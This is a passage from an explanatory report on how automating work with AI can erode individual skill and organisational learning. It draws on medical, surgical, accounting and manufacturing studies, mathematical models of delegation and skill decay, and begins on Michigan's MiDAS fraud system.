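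Unlike an accountant with a calculator, a doctor may also need the skill while the machine is working. Levartovsky and Kopylov warned that AI can improve the detection of adenomas without improving that of serrated polyps, which are flatter growths that can also become cancer. A doctor who has stopped searching and waits for the AI's marks will miss any that the AI doesn't mark, even when the system is running normally.

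Van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI turned off. Measuring only combined performance could hide a decline in doctors' skill for years, because the AI would still find most of what the doctors no longer see.

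## What organisations stop learning when work is automated

An organisation can lose knowledge even if all its staff keep their skills. Much of its knowledge comes from staff who notice that an unusual case resembles others and tell someone who can change the rules. Automation can interrupt this process even as individual decisions become more accurate.

### From an odd claim to a new rule

Suppose a small home insurer receives nine genuine claims for flooded kitchens in two months, none of them large. In every case, the same brand of plastic hose connector cracked about three years after a plumber fitted it. A claims handler who has paid two of the claims recognises the cracked connector in a photograph attached to a third. The handler mentions it to a colleague who has seen another, and their team leader tells the people who write the insurer's rules. The insurer tries to recover its money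 from the manufacturer, warns its customers and starts asking about connectors when it sells a policy.

If software handles the claims instead, it checks that each policy covers floods, that the amount is plausible and that nothing suggests fraud. It correctly pays all nine claims within minutes. The database lists each cause as "water leak, kitchen", so the brand of connector appears only in the photographs.

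| Step | Claims handlers | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the case | A handler reads the claim and looks at the photograph | Only the software processes the claim |
| Noticing the pattern | A handler remembers similar photographs | Someone must have set up a search that covers photographs |
| Reporting it | The handler tells the team leader | An alert must reach someone who understands it |
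| Changing the rule | Every handler has to learn the new rule | One update applies to every later claim |

The automated process loses the signal at the second step because no one has set up the software to do more than separate valid claims from invalid ones. If the insurer did find the pattern, though, automation would make the new rule easier to apply.

Automating work can weaken an organisation's learning in four ways: fewer people see cases, juniors lose the tasks that trained them, unwritten knowledge leaves with staff, and the organisation observes outcomes for only some of its decisions.

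### Fewer people see the cases

People have to see several similar cases before they can recognise a pattern. If six handlers share the nine claims at random, there is an 84 percent chance that at least one of them sees three or more. If software pays a random 90 percent of claims and one handler deals with the rest, the chance falls to 5 percent. Even without automation, the chance is only about 2 percent if sixty handlers share the claims, so a large insurer depends on its staff comparing notes.

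Automation may also reduce the variety in how an organisation works. *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu, 2022) starts from organisational routines, the repeated patterns of action that people develop by dealing with their surroundings. Staff with different experience develop different routines. One handler might pay a flood claim based on the photographs alone, while another always asks for a plumber's report and so learns about the connector.

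A machine-learning system applies one statistical model to every claim. Balasubramanian and colleagues propose that replacing people with such systems makes routines less diverse and reduces what the organisation knows about causes and context. They expect this to worsen the "myopia of learning", the tendency to focus on what works here and now. Balasubramanian (2024), in *In the News and Trending*, gives the example of software that picks five people from 100 applications in seconds but may pass over an excellent candidate who does not fit the pattern of past decisions.

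The article does not test this theory on any organisation. Balasubramanian also notes that the research did not consider recent generative AI, which might absorb more of what people know. Varied routines also have a drawback, since two customers with the same flood may get different treatment. An insurer could deliberately create useful variety by having its software request a plumber's report for a random 2 percent of floods. That would be a better experiment than relying on differences in handlers' habits, but someone has to think of it and pay for reports that most claims do not need.

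### Juniors lose the work that trained them

Working on simple claims also teaches new handlers what an ordinary claim looks like. If software processes the simple claims and staff handle only the hard ones, the insurer needs experienced staff but no longer has the work that trained them.

The best-known field evidence on lost apprenticeship comes from surgery. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane spent two years observing surgical training at five hospitals and interviewed people at 13 leading teaching hospitals. In open surgery, trainees assist from the start and do more as they improve. A surgeon using a robot can control the instruments alone from a console, so the trainees Beane studied had a much smaller part in robotic operations. Only a minority became competent with the robot. They did so partly by bending the rules of their training, for example by specialising early and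 operating with little supervision.

Beane's study of robotic surgery shows how a tool can end an apprenticeship just by letting an expert work without help. The surgeon still controlled the robot, so the study is not about automated decisions. A senior lawyer who drafts contracts with AI instead of a junior colleague could end an apprenticeship in the same way, even if the lawyer checks every clause.

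The shortage may take years to appear. Suppose the insurer has 20 senior investigators, two retire each year, and training a replacement takes five years. If it stops taking trainees today, those already in training will fill the vacancies for five years and nothing will seem wrong. The number of investigators then falls by two a year. If the insurer starts training people again after year seven, when 16 investigators remain, only six will be left by the time the first new ones are ready. It could recruit from competitors if they had kept training people.

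Managers may also find it harder to tell who is learning. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* points out that organisations have long treated a good report or case note as evidence that its writer understood the subject. A report that AI could have produced no longer provides that evidence. The paper argues that the early signs of lost capacity can therefore look like improvement, and that each task successfully delegated to AI can remove another chance to learn. It offers no data, but it identifies a problem for any employer that judges trainees by their finished work.

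### Knowledge that leaves with staff

Research on organisational forgetting tries to measure how fast a company's experience disappears. It builds on the learning curve, which describes how the labour needed to make each unit falls as a company gains experience:

L = A × E^θ

L is the labour per unit, E is experience, A is a constant and θ is a negative number. The traditional version measures experience by total past output, so experience can never fall. In the version with forgetting, the company loses a fixed share of its experience each month and gains new experience from what it produces.

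Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, applied this idea to American shipyards in the Second World War. They found that knowledge gained through production depreciated rapidly, and that measuring it by total past output greatly overstated how much remained.

In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied the 250 L-1011 airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. By the 112th aircraft, the labour needed had fallen to about a sixth of what the first one took, but it then rose again. The traditional learning curve fitted the first 112 aircraft well but not the rest. Allowing for forgetting reduced the unexplained variation by more than three-quarters.

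Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept 96 percent of its experience from one month to the next, or 61 percent over a year. At that rate, a company with steady production would end up with experience equivalent to 25 months' output. If it halved production and kept it there, its experience would eventually halve too, and each aircraft would need about 55 percent more labour. Layoffs and staff turnover were a likely cause of the loss. Under the union agreement, filling a single vacancy could move as many as ten workers into jobs that were new to them.

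Later researchers found much less forgetting in both industries. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the shipyards using data from original records in the US National Archives and found far lower rates of forgetting. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, reports that Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski re-examined the L-1011 and also had detailed data on another airliner, the MD-80, because two of them had worked for its manufacturer. Parts shortages, strikes and airlines' demands for spare parts explained most of the rise in the MD-80's costs. At both manufacturers, costs rose only slightly around a strike and soon returned to normal. The three researchers concluded that forgetting was real but much less important than earlier work had suggested, although they had to use an indirect measure of parts shortages at Lockheed.

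These studies provide evidence that organisations lose some experience when activity falls, though researchers still dispute the rate. None of the studies is about automation, but they are relevant because automation also reduces the amount of work people do and may lead some of them to leave. They don't establish that departing staff take the knowledge with them. Benkard could not separate what individuals forgot from what the company lost through turnover, and Argote and colleagues found no significant effect of hiring and firing in the shipyards.

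### An accounting firm that lost a skill and rebuilt it

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence from a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, given the pseudonym AccComp. The work was fixed asset accounting, which tracks how buildings, machines and vehicles lose value. In AccComp's country, a company's accounts and its tax filings can show different figures, and the differences build up over the years if nobody adjusts them. There is little official guidance, so accountants learn mostly from practice.

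In 2008 AccComp bought software that calculated the figures and produced reports ready for the tax office. Previously frequent errors disappeared, and the tax office rarely needed to ask questions. One accountant recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". Accountants were legally responsible for the reports but submitted them without checking. Two accountants who had joined around the time the software arrived never learned the finer points of the work.

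AccComp had taken precautions. The software provided explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely read them. The firm also chose one accountant to attend outside training and teach the others. Outside training was optional for the others, and nobody tested what they knew. One recalled often not listening in the internal sessions, expecting the software to handle any change in the law. This arrangement left much of the firm's expertise with one person.

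In 2015 managers wanted one system for the whole firm, so they replaced the software with a general accounting system that lacked these functions. The accountant with the expertise disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had allocated the differences between the accounting and tax figures. The old software had done this automatically, and the remaining accountants had not known it was necessary. AccComp had to hire consultants from the software's developer to trace the problem and correct the reports.

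To rebuild the skill, accountants studied the law and the old software's manual, and used the software's spreadsheets and past client files to work out how it had calculated its figures. The firm ran workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and had staff write their own manuals. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. Managers then added some automation to the new system, but expected the whole team to understand the work instead of relying on its leader.

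Three of the four mechanisms appear in this case: accountants stopped working through the calculations, newer staff never learned them, and the person who knew most left. However, the errors came after AccComp removed the software. While the software was in use, the accounts were more accurate than before, so the case is evidence of a lost fallback skill rather than of machine errors that people failed to notice. An organisation that never had to give up its software might not have been harmed by losing that skill.

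The evidence also has limits. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, 13 of them at AccComp, in 25 interviews between 2016 and 2020. They had no test of the accountants' skills from before 2008 and no similar firm for comparison, so they relied on what people remembered knowing. But the missing allocations are harder to dispute than those memories, and outsiders noticed them.

While AccComp used the software, the company that developed it still had the knowledge, so AccComp depended on its supplier. Relying on a supplier's expertise is often reasonable, and Penttinen, in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, accepts that companies have to let some skills go to benefit from technology. On this view, the problem arises when staff remain accountable for work they no longer understand. AccComp's accountants were in that position, which would have been unfair to them even if the software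 had stayed in use.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

An organisation can also fail to learn because its own decisions determine which outcomes it sees. If the insurer pays a claim without investigating, it may never find out whether the claim was fraudulent.

de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, show mathematically how this can stop a supervisor from learning whether a machine has better judgement. Their example is a doctor deciding whether to perform a biopsy, but the argument also applies to fraud. A manager receives the software's advice on each claim, forms their own opinion and decides whether to investigate. They start out unsure whether the software is better or worse than they are, and revise that belief as results come in. The crucial assumption is what de Véricourt and Gurkan call verification bias, meaning that the manager revises the belief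 only after cases on which they acted.

Suppose a better system would flag 90 percent of fraudulent claims and 10 percent of honest ones, while a worse system would flag 70 percent and 20 percent. The insurer has the better one, but the manager does not know this. Out of 1,000 claims, 100 are fraudulent. If the manager follows the software, this is what happens:

| Claims | Number | Does the manager learn the truth? | Effect on the odds that the system is the better one |
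|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent, flagged | 90 | Yes | Each multiplies them by 1.29 |
| Honest, flagged | 90 | Yes | Each halves them |
| Honest, not flagged | 810 | No | Each would have multiplied them by 1.125 |
| Fraudulent, not flagged | 10 | No | Each would have divided them by 3 |

Each multiplier is the rate at which the better system would give that result divided by the rate for the worse one. For example, the better system flags 90 percent of frauds and the worse one 70 percent, so the multiplier for a confirmed fraud is 90 divided by 70, or about 1.29. It takes almost three confirmed frauds to make up for one false alarm. The manager sees as many false alarms as confirmed frauds, and so loses confidence in software that is better than they are. The full results would have raised the manager's confidence, mainly because of the 810 honest claims the software correctly passed.

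Once their confidence in the software is low enough, the manager goes back to using their own judgement about which claims to investigate. They then learn more, because they can compare the software's advice with the truth whether or not it flagged the claim. Their confidence recovers, they start following the software again, and the false alarms lower their confidence again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if cases that need action are rare enough. With the figures above, that means less than about 23 percent of claims are fraudulent.

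The opposite mistake is possible when fraud is common. If half of the 1,000 claims were fraudulent, a manager who followed the worse system would see 350 confirmed frauds and only 100 false alarms. Their confidence would tend to grow and, depending partly on luck in the early cases, they could become permanently convinced that the worse system was the better one. With these figures, the risk exists whenever more than about 44 percent of claims are fraudulent.

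A manager who always decides alone and checks the software's advice afterwards eventually learns the truth, whereas one who always follows the software can settle on a false belief. Full automation resembles the second arrangement because the insurer sees outcomes only for the claims its software selected for investigation.

The argument also suggests why people might overrule good software without inherently distrusting machines. The way they work may have prevented them from finding out that the software was better, according to ESMT Berlin's (2023) account of the research.

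The result depends heavily on verification bias. A more careful manager could learn something by counting flags, since the better system would flag 180 of the 1,000 claims and the worse one 250. But managers rarely know in advance how accurate a good or bad system would be, or how many claims are fraudulent. The problem also affects organisations that use no AI, because handlers who investigate only suspicious claims never learn about the fraud they missed. Several handlers with different suspicions, though, will investigate a wider range of claims than one model would flag. An insurer could recover the missing information by investigating a random sample of the claims its software passed, which would require far less human work than reviewing every claim.

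### What automated systems make easier to learn

Automation can also help an organisation learn. Software can record the information it used and the decision it reached on every claim, whereas a handler may never write down their reasons. If an engineer warned the insurer about the connector, an AI system could search the photographs from 100,000 old claims better than any team of handlers could. It could also look for unusual clusters of claims, even if nobody knew what had caused them.

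Corrections spread faster too. When tax law changed at AccComp, the developer updated the software for everyone, whereas each accountant would have had to learn the change separately. For seven years this worked better than relying on people's knowledge. But a mistaken update also reaches every case at once, and there may be no colleague still working the old way whose different result would reveal it.

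Records only help if they contain the relevant facts and someone examines them. Claims handlers notice cracked connectors while paying claims, at no extra cost. After automation, the insurer has to pay for this learning separately, by storing the photographs, running the searches and employing someone who can tell a dangerous connector from a coincidence. An insurer that did all this could well learn more than it did with handlers, but one that automated to save money might not want to spend part of the savings looking for problems it doesn't know it has.

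### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have compared, over several years, how quickly fully automated and partly human organisations discover their errors. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether full automation makes errors go unnoticed for longer.

Even the broader effects of automating office work have received little study. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) observe that research on business processes has mostly examined how to automate them rather than what happens afterwards. They reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* to see what office automation could learn from other fields. The papers report the same loss of knowledge and difficulty taking over from automation that Bainbridge described. However, most such research concerns people controlling complex technical systems, such as aircraft and power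 plants, and Vu and colleagues warn that the findings may not transfer directly to offices.

Companies have little reason to help fill the gap, since admitting that staff have lost essential skills could damage their reputation. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues discovered AccComp's problem by accident, while interviewing accountants about automation in general. Organisations' own error records would not settle the question, because they omit errors nobody noticed. To settle it, researchers would have to plant known errors in both kinds of organisation, or have independent experts re-examine a random sample of old decisions.

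## Models of skill and reliance over time

Without such long-run comparisons, researchers have used mathematical models to work out what would happen if people lost skill when machines did the work. The models can show which assumptions lead to a lasting loss and how much human involvement would prevent one, but they cannot show that people do lose skill.

Four recent models use different symbols, so this section puts them into one notation. A person's unaided skill, s, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (the best a person can reach). The engagement share h is the fraction of the work in which people stay actively involved, and p = 1 − h is the fraction they delegate to AI. The AI failure rate π is the probability that the AI cannot be relied on for a case, and a is the AI's skill when it works.

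### Skill with a fixed delegated share

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, treat skill as a balance between practice and forgetting. When people do a task themselves, feedback closes part of the gap between their skill and perfect performance. When they delegate it, they forget part of what they know. Skill stops changing when learning equals forgetting:

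(1 − p)(1 − s) = Δps

Here Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. Solving for s gives the level at which skill settles:

s = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp)

If Δ is 2, someone who delegates 10 percent of their work ends up with a skill of 0.82, someone who delegates half ends up with 0.33, and someone who delegates 90 percent ends up with 0.05. Initial skill makes no difference in the long run, so a veteran and a novice who delegate the same share end up equally skilled.

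*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) assumes that people learn and forget at the same rate (Δ = 1). Skill then settles at 1 − p, so an analyst who uses AI for half of the work keeps half of their potential skill. A rule that made people do a tenth of the work would preserve only 10 percent of full skill under this assumption and 5 percent under the other.

### When reliance responds to results

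People rarely delegate a fixed share of their work to AI. In Huang and Vishnoi's main model, people delegate more when the AI's work is better than their own and less when it is worse. They consider only current results and ignore how delegation will affect their skill.

Suppose Δ is again 2, and the AI and two analysts all start with a skill of 0.5. The first analyst delegates 30 percent of their work and the second delegates 40 percent. If the first analyst kept delegating 30 percent, their skill would settle at 0.54, so they slowly become better than the AI. They then delegate less, get more practice and improve further, until they do everything themselves at full skill. If the second analyst kept delegating 40 percent, their skill would settle at 0.43, so they become worse than the AI. They then delegate more, lose more skill and eventually delegate everything.

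Huang and Vishnoi prove that these are the only two stable outcomes. For someone exactly as skilled as this AI, the threshold between them is a delegated share of one-third. The threshold is lower for less skilled people, which makes early reliance especially risky for beginners.

The better the AI, the less work a person can delegate without eventually losing their skill. If the AI's skill is 0.8, someone with the same skill can delegate only 11 percent, and someone with a skill of 0.5 can delegate no more than that. The first analyst, who delegates 30 percent, would reach full skill with the weaker AI but lose all of it with the better one.

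Better AI can also make the problem take longer to notice. A learner who starts with a skill of 0.4 and never uses AI would need about seven times as long to catch up with an AI of skill 0.8 as with one of skill 0.5. Until then, people who rely on the AI may well produce better work than the learner.

The long-run harm also depends on the assumption that, without AI, everyone would eventually reach perfect performance and overtake the machine. An analyst who depends entirely on an AI of skill 0.5 therefore produces far worse work than they could have done alone. With an AI of skill 0.8 the shortfall is smaller, so better AI makes more people dependent but reduces the quality of each person's work less. If AI were already better than any person could become, delegating everything would produce the best work, at least while the AI was available. The model would then give no reason to limit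 delegation. Preparing for failures could be a reason, but the model does not include them.

In variations of Huang and Vishnoi's model, more people end up dependent on the AI if they overestimate it. If people learn by studying its output, they can still become dependent, but they lose less skill. For example, when the AI's skill is 0.8 and learning from its output is half as strong as forgetting, their skill settles at about 0.27 instead of zero.

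The equations also imply that requiring a high enough minimum of human involvement could remove the dependent outcome. With an AI of skill 0.5, people who had to do more than two-thirds of the work themselves would always overtake the AI eventually, and would then choose to delegate less. With an AI of skill 0.8, the minimum would have to be more than eight-ninths. A lower minimum would stop skill from falling to zero, but would leave it at the level given by the formula for a fixed share.

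### The augmentation trap

The analysts lose their skill because they do not foresee the loss. Caosun and Aral instead assume that whoever decides how much to use AI knows exactly how skill will decline and chooses the path with the highest total output, giving less weight to later output. Skill can still decline so far that the worker ends up producing less than before the AI arrived, an outcome they call steady-state loss.

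In the simplest version, AI adds the same amount to output whatever the worker's skill. Suppose output is s + p − p², where s is skill and p is the share of work delegated to AI. The last term reflects that people delegate the easiest tasks first, so each further task brings a smaller gain. A worker starts with a skill of 1 and discounts the future at 10 percent a year, and skill adjusts at a rate of 0.3 a year. The worker does best by delegating 12.5 percent of the work. Output jumps from 1 to 1.11, then falls as skill declines. It drops below 1 after about seven years and settles at 0.98. The worker is still better off overall because the gains come first.

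Steady-state loss is therefore a poor argument by itself for a minimum-involvement rule. A worker who accepts the loss makes a reasonable trade, like someone who takes a well-paid job with a weaker pension. The loss also depends on the worker's impatience, and in this example it would disappear if the worker cared about distant years as much as the present.

The augmentation trap is a narrower idea. It occurs when the worker would have been better off over their whole career if the organisation had never adopted AI. Workers who choose their own level of use cannot fall into it, because they could always have chosen not to use AI. The trap requires someone else to make the decision, such as a manager who expects to leave in three years and therefore discounts the future at 33 percent a year. The table gives the results for the same worker and the same tool, with all output counted as the worker's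 gain:

| | No AI | Worker decides | Manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share delegated | 0% | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| Output just after adoption | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Output in the long run | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Total value to the worker | 10.00 | 10.16 | 9.97 |

The manager gets the larger gain at the start and leaves before most of the loss. In this example, the worker's total loss is only 0.3 percent. It would be larger if the worker also valued the skill for other reasons, such as the ability to change employers. Caosun and Aral include this possibility and find that it can create a trap even when the manager and the worker are equally patient.

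If the tool is productive enough, steady-state output is higher than it was without AI. In this example, that happens if the gain from the first tasks delegated is more than 25 percent larger. Skill would be lower still, but the AI would more than make up for it. This is possible because the model puts no limit on how much AI can add, whereas Huang and Vishnoi assume that the AI never does better than a fully trained person.

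Caosun and Aral also find conditions in which workers split permanently into two groups. This can happen when AI mostly replaces skill instead of making it more productive, so the least skilled gain most from delegating. In one example, workers who start below a third of their potential eventually lose all their skill, while those who start above that level reach their full potential. The result resembles the two analysts' outcomes, but here the decision-maker foresees it, so better information about skill loss would not always prevent it.

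The dividing line rises as the decision-maker becomes less patient. An impatient manager could therefore cause a junior to lose all their skill when the junior, given the choice, would have used less AI and become an expert.

### The reliability paradox

Neither of these models includes the chance that the AI fails. Singh and colleagues do include it, and assume that people learn partly by taking over when it happens. For someone less skilled than the AI, the change in skill from one period to the next is:

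(1 − π)(a − s)[φπh − γ(1 − h)]

The learning rate is φ and the erosion rate is γ. Engaged people learn at a rate of φπh, which is higher when the AI fails more often. They lose skill at a rate of γ(1 − h) through the work they leave to it. The factor (1 − π) reduces both learning and erosion when the AI rarely works. Skill stays constant when the terms in the square brackets cancel:

φπh = γ(1 − h)

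Collecting the terms in h gives h(φπ + γ) = γ, so the engagement share that just preserves skill is:

h_min = γ/(φπ + γ)

As AI becomes more reliable, π falls and h_min rises, so people need to stay involved in more of the work even though their help is needed less often. Bauer, who restates the result, calls this the reliability paradox. If learning and erosion are equally fast, h_min is 0.77 when the AI fails in 30 percent of cases, 0.91 when it fails in 10 percent and 0.99 when it fails in 1 percent.

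These figures would make a minimum-involvement rule almost pointless for very reliable AI, since people would have to stay involved in nearly everything. But they rest on the assumption that only failures teach. A reviewer who works through a correct output and understands why it is correct may also learn something. The table allows for this, again with equal rates of learning and erosion:

| AI failure rate | Only failures teach | A correct output teaches a tenth as much | Half as much | Just as much |
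|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

If people learn half as much from a correct output as from a failure, cutting the failure rate from 30 to 1 percent raises the required share only from 0.61 to 0.66. The paradox holds as long as people learn more from failures, but the effect may be too small to matter. The call-centre agents who worked faster during outages had apparently learned from their assistant's suggestions, which is evidence against the idea that people learn only from failures. Singh and colleagues show mathematically that the required share rises with reliability for a range of learning patterns, but this result does not hold if people learn only from exposure to a working AI.

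The paradox is a weaker objection to scheduled practice with the AI turned off, because people then work unaided however reliable the AI is.

Bauer gives required shares of 0.92 for radiology, with a failure rate of 10 percent, and 0.75 for software development, with a failure rate of 30 percent. The two occupations also have different rates of learning and erosion, so comparing these shares does not isolate the effect of reliability. The published figures imply that learning is about 1.1 times as fast as erosion in software development, but only about 0.9 times as fast in radiology. With the software ratio, radiology would need a share of 0.90. Most of the difference between the occupations therefore comes from the assumed failure rates, but only because the formula assumes that learning comes from failures.

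The formula may also exaggerate the importance of small differences in engagement. With equal rates and a 10 percent failure rate, skill would eventually fall to zero if a company kept engagement at 0.90, but rise to the AI's level if it kept engagement at 0.92. In Huang and Vishnoi's model with a fixed share, the same change would raise skill only from 0.82 to 0.85.

The difference comes from how the models treat forgetting. Huang and Vishnoi assume that people forget a share of what they know, so the loss slows as less remains. Singh and colleagues assume that skill loss is proportional to the gap between the person and the AI, so it speeds up as the person falls further behind. In Bauer's software example, someone who stops engaging entirely has no skill left by the third period. The research on memory and practice described earlier does not obviously support accelerating loss, and a novice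 would seem to have less to forget than an expert. An organisation should therefore not treat h_min as a precise target.

### Which workers a company keeps engaged

A company might not choose the share of human involvement that preserves skill, because involving an employee who works less well than the AI reduces output towards the employee's standard. Singh and colleagues use a two-period model to ask when a profitable company would accept this loss.

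The first case is a company whose workers cannot leave. Its only reason to preserve skill is to have a fallback when the AI fails. It chooses a target level of skill for the second period and engages each worker just enough to reach it. The least skilled workers get the most engagement. They have the largest gap to close, so each unit of engagement teaches them more, and the company pays less for the added skill because wages rise faster at higher skill levels.

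In one of the paper's examples, the AI has a skill of 0.5 and the company aims for a fallback skill of about 0.25. The company fully engages workers whose skill is below about 0.22, partly engages those between 0.22 and 0.29, and leaves the work of those above 0.29 to the AI. The more skilled workers lose some of their ability, but the company accepts this as long as they stay above the target.

Capability is how well the AI performs when it works, and reliability is how often it works. Greater future reliability reduces how much the company invests in skill, but greater future capability does not change the investment, because the company needs its workers only when the AI is not working. In the example, lowering the failure rate the company expects in the second period from 35 to 30 percent would be enough for it to engage none of the workers the model covers.

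As an AI system becomes more reliable, people therefore need to do a larger share of the work themselves to keep their skills, while the company is willing to give them a smaller share. This does not prove that the company is making a mistake, since human skill is worth less as a fallback when it is rarely needed.

The pattern can reverse when workers can change employers. Singh and colleagues assume that competing companies pay the same wage for the same skill, so they attract workers by offering jobs that teach more. A company then has most reason to involve workers just below the AI's level. Involving them reduces output only slightly because they are nearly as good as the AI, and they gain more from extra skill because wages rise faster at higher skill levels. In a separate numerical study, the main results held when companies could also offer bonuses.

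Labour-market competition might therefore protect the skills of strong workers while leaving beginners with little to do. This would worsen the shortage of trained juniors that can follow automation. It also suggests that a minimum level of human involvement, if averaged across a whole workforce, could fail to give practice to the people who need it most.

Mobility also changes the effects of AI progress. A more capable AI now increases engagement because, in this model, workers learn more when the gap between them and the AI is larger. A more reliable AI can increase or reduce engagement. In one example, engagement is highest when the AI fails about half the time, because workers learn most from a mix of working with the AI and replacing it. This peak weakens or disappears if workers learn only from the AI's successes or only from its failures.

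Being able to change jobs does not always help even the strongest workers. If they choose jobs with little regard for what they will learn, a company that invests in skill gains few recruits and may lose the people it trains. It then invests less than a company whose workers cannot leave. Two identical companies can also end up with one training workers and the other hiring them afterwards. In one example, the company that does not train earns 7.73 per worker and the one that does earns 7.47. A rule that applied to both companies would stop one from leaving all the training to the other.

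### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

In Singh and colleagues' model, human skill matters to production mainly when the AI fails. Gan and Gan instead consider people and an automated checker looking for errors together. People add information even when the checker works properly, so improving the checker can make their skill less valuable in everyday operation.

The model uses the sensitivity index d′. If the human and automated evidence are independent, their contributions to the square of d′ add up:

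d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

Gan and Gan set the baseline, which is what people could detect without special training, at 0.25. Human skill is measured here by how much it adds to d′², so it is on a different scale from s and can exceed 1. The false-alarm rate stays at 5 percent.

Suppose an organisation has one unit of human skill and is considering a second. The second unit would raise detection from 30 to 44 percent without a checker, from 59 to 68 percent with a weak checker that contributes 2.25, and only from 99.4 to 99.6 percent with a strong checker that contributes 16. A manager with the strong checker would therefore gain almost nothing from further training on an ordinary day.

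Gan and Gan then calculate how much practice and training an organisation would choose if it wanted to minimise the total cost of maintaining skill and missing errors. The organisation expects the checker to be unavailable 20 percent of the time and bears all the harm from errors. After a long period in which the checker works, the results are:

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill | Errors detected with the checker | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
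|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

People are worst at catching errors on their own when the organisation has been using the best checker. When that checker first fails, they miss 78.5 percent of errors, not much better than the 87.4 percent they would miss with no special training. Most of the difference disappears within ten periods, but only because the organisation starts rebuilding immediately and the new training takes effect in the next period.

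Total expected cost still falls as the checker becomes more informative. For organisations that start with the same skill, it drops from 1.835 per period with the least informative checker to 0.701 with the most informative one. Over a long history that includes interruptions, the organisation with the most informative checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the least informative. During interruptions alone, however, the organisation with the most informative checker misses more errors, 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent.

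This is a serious problem for the claim that organisations should preserve skill even when AI is better. If errors do the same damage whenever they occur, the organisation with the weaker fallback causes less harm overall. A minimum level of human involvement would be easier to justify if errors during interruptions were especially damaging or frequent. For example, a software change that disabled the checker might also introduce faults, or an attacker might wait until the checker was down.

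Incentives can weaken the fallback further. If an organisation with the intermediate checker bears only 30 percent of the harm from missed errors, it keeps 0.57 units of skill instead of 2.46, and detects 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails instead of 50 percent. Making the organisation pay for all the harm would correct this without requiring any particular amount of human work, but the lower detection rates in the table would remain.

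The value of training people depends on the pattern of the checker's outages as well as their total length. If the checker is unavailable 20 percent of the time in short, unpredictable outages, training is equally valuable whether or not the checker is working today. If the same downtime comes in long outages, training is worth more once an outage has begun than while the checker is working. An organisation whose checker has run smoothly for years may therefore be least prepared for the longest outages.

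The model's central assumption is that human skill and the checker are substitutes. This holds in the model if the organisation tolerates a false-alarm rate above about 2.3 percent, or if the checker and the baseline evidence together catch at least half of the errors. It may not hold where expertise helps people use the checker. An experienced engineer might recognise which of a hundred automated warnings is serious, while a novice ignores them all. A better checker could then make expertise more valuable. The additive formula also assumes that people and the checker make independent mistakes and that people make full use of the checker's evidence, so it leaves out automation bias.

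### Numbers that nobody has measured

None of these models is estimated from long-run data on people's skills. Huang and Vishnoi say theirs describes qualitative patterns, and Gan and Gan call their parameters illustrative. Caosun and Aral use numerical examples, as do Singh and colleagues. Bauer bases values partly on published studies, including the Polish colonoscopy study, but treats those values as rough magnitudes.

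The missing numbers could completely change the case for a small minimum. Suppose a rule requires people to do 10 percent of the work themselves. In Huang and Vishnoi's formula for a fixed share, the skill they keep depends on Δ:

| Strength of forgetting relative to learning (Δ) | Skill kept by doing 10% of the work |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 |

The rule preserves nearly all of people's skill with little downside if they forget much more slowly than they learn, but almost none if they forget as fast as they learn. The studies of doctors and pilots do not show which case is more realistic, because they did not track how skill changed with the share of work people delegated. The rate of forgetting relative to learning probably also differs between tasks, since cognitive skills seem to fade faster than physical ones.

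Huang and Vishnoi describe how researchers could estimate the line that the model predicts between people who become independent of AI and people who become dependent on it. Researchers would record how much work each person delegates, give people randomly chosen tasks to do without AI, and score the AI alone on similar tasks. Repeating these measurements over time would give the rates of learning and forgetting needed to estimate the line. If people who started on opposite sides of it ended up with similar skills, the model would be wrong. So far, Huang and Vishnoi have illustrated the method only with synthetic data.

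## Cases where human review was removed or became nominal

Official inquiries and court cases provide some of the real-world evidence that these models lack. The two best-documented cases are welfare systems in Michigan and Australia. Their best-known errors came from simple arithmetic, not machine learning, so the cases are better evidence about removing human checks than about the mistakes current AI makes.

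### Michigan's fraud findings

Staff at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used to decide whether someone had claimed benefits fraudulently. In October 2013 the agency handed much of this work to the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which flagged suspicious claims and could issue a fraud finding by itself. According to Government Technology, MiDAS ran without human backup until 7 August 2015, and its findings covered cases dating back to 2007. The state imposed penalties on people accused of fraud, took money from their wages and tax refunds, and brought criminal charges against some of them.

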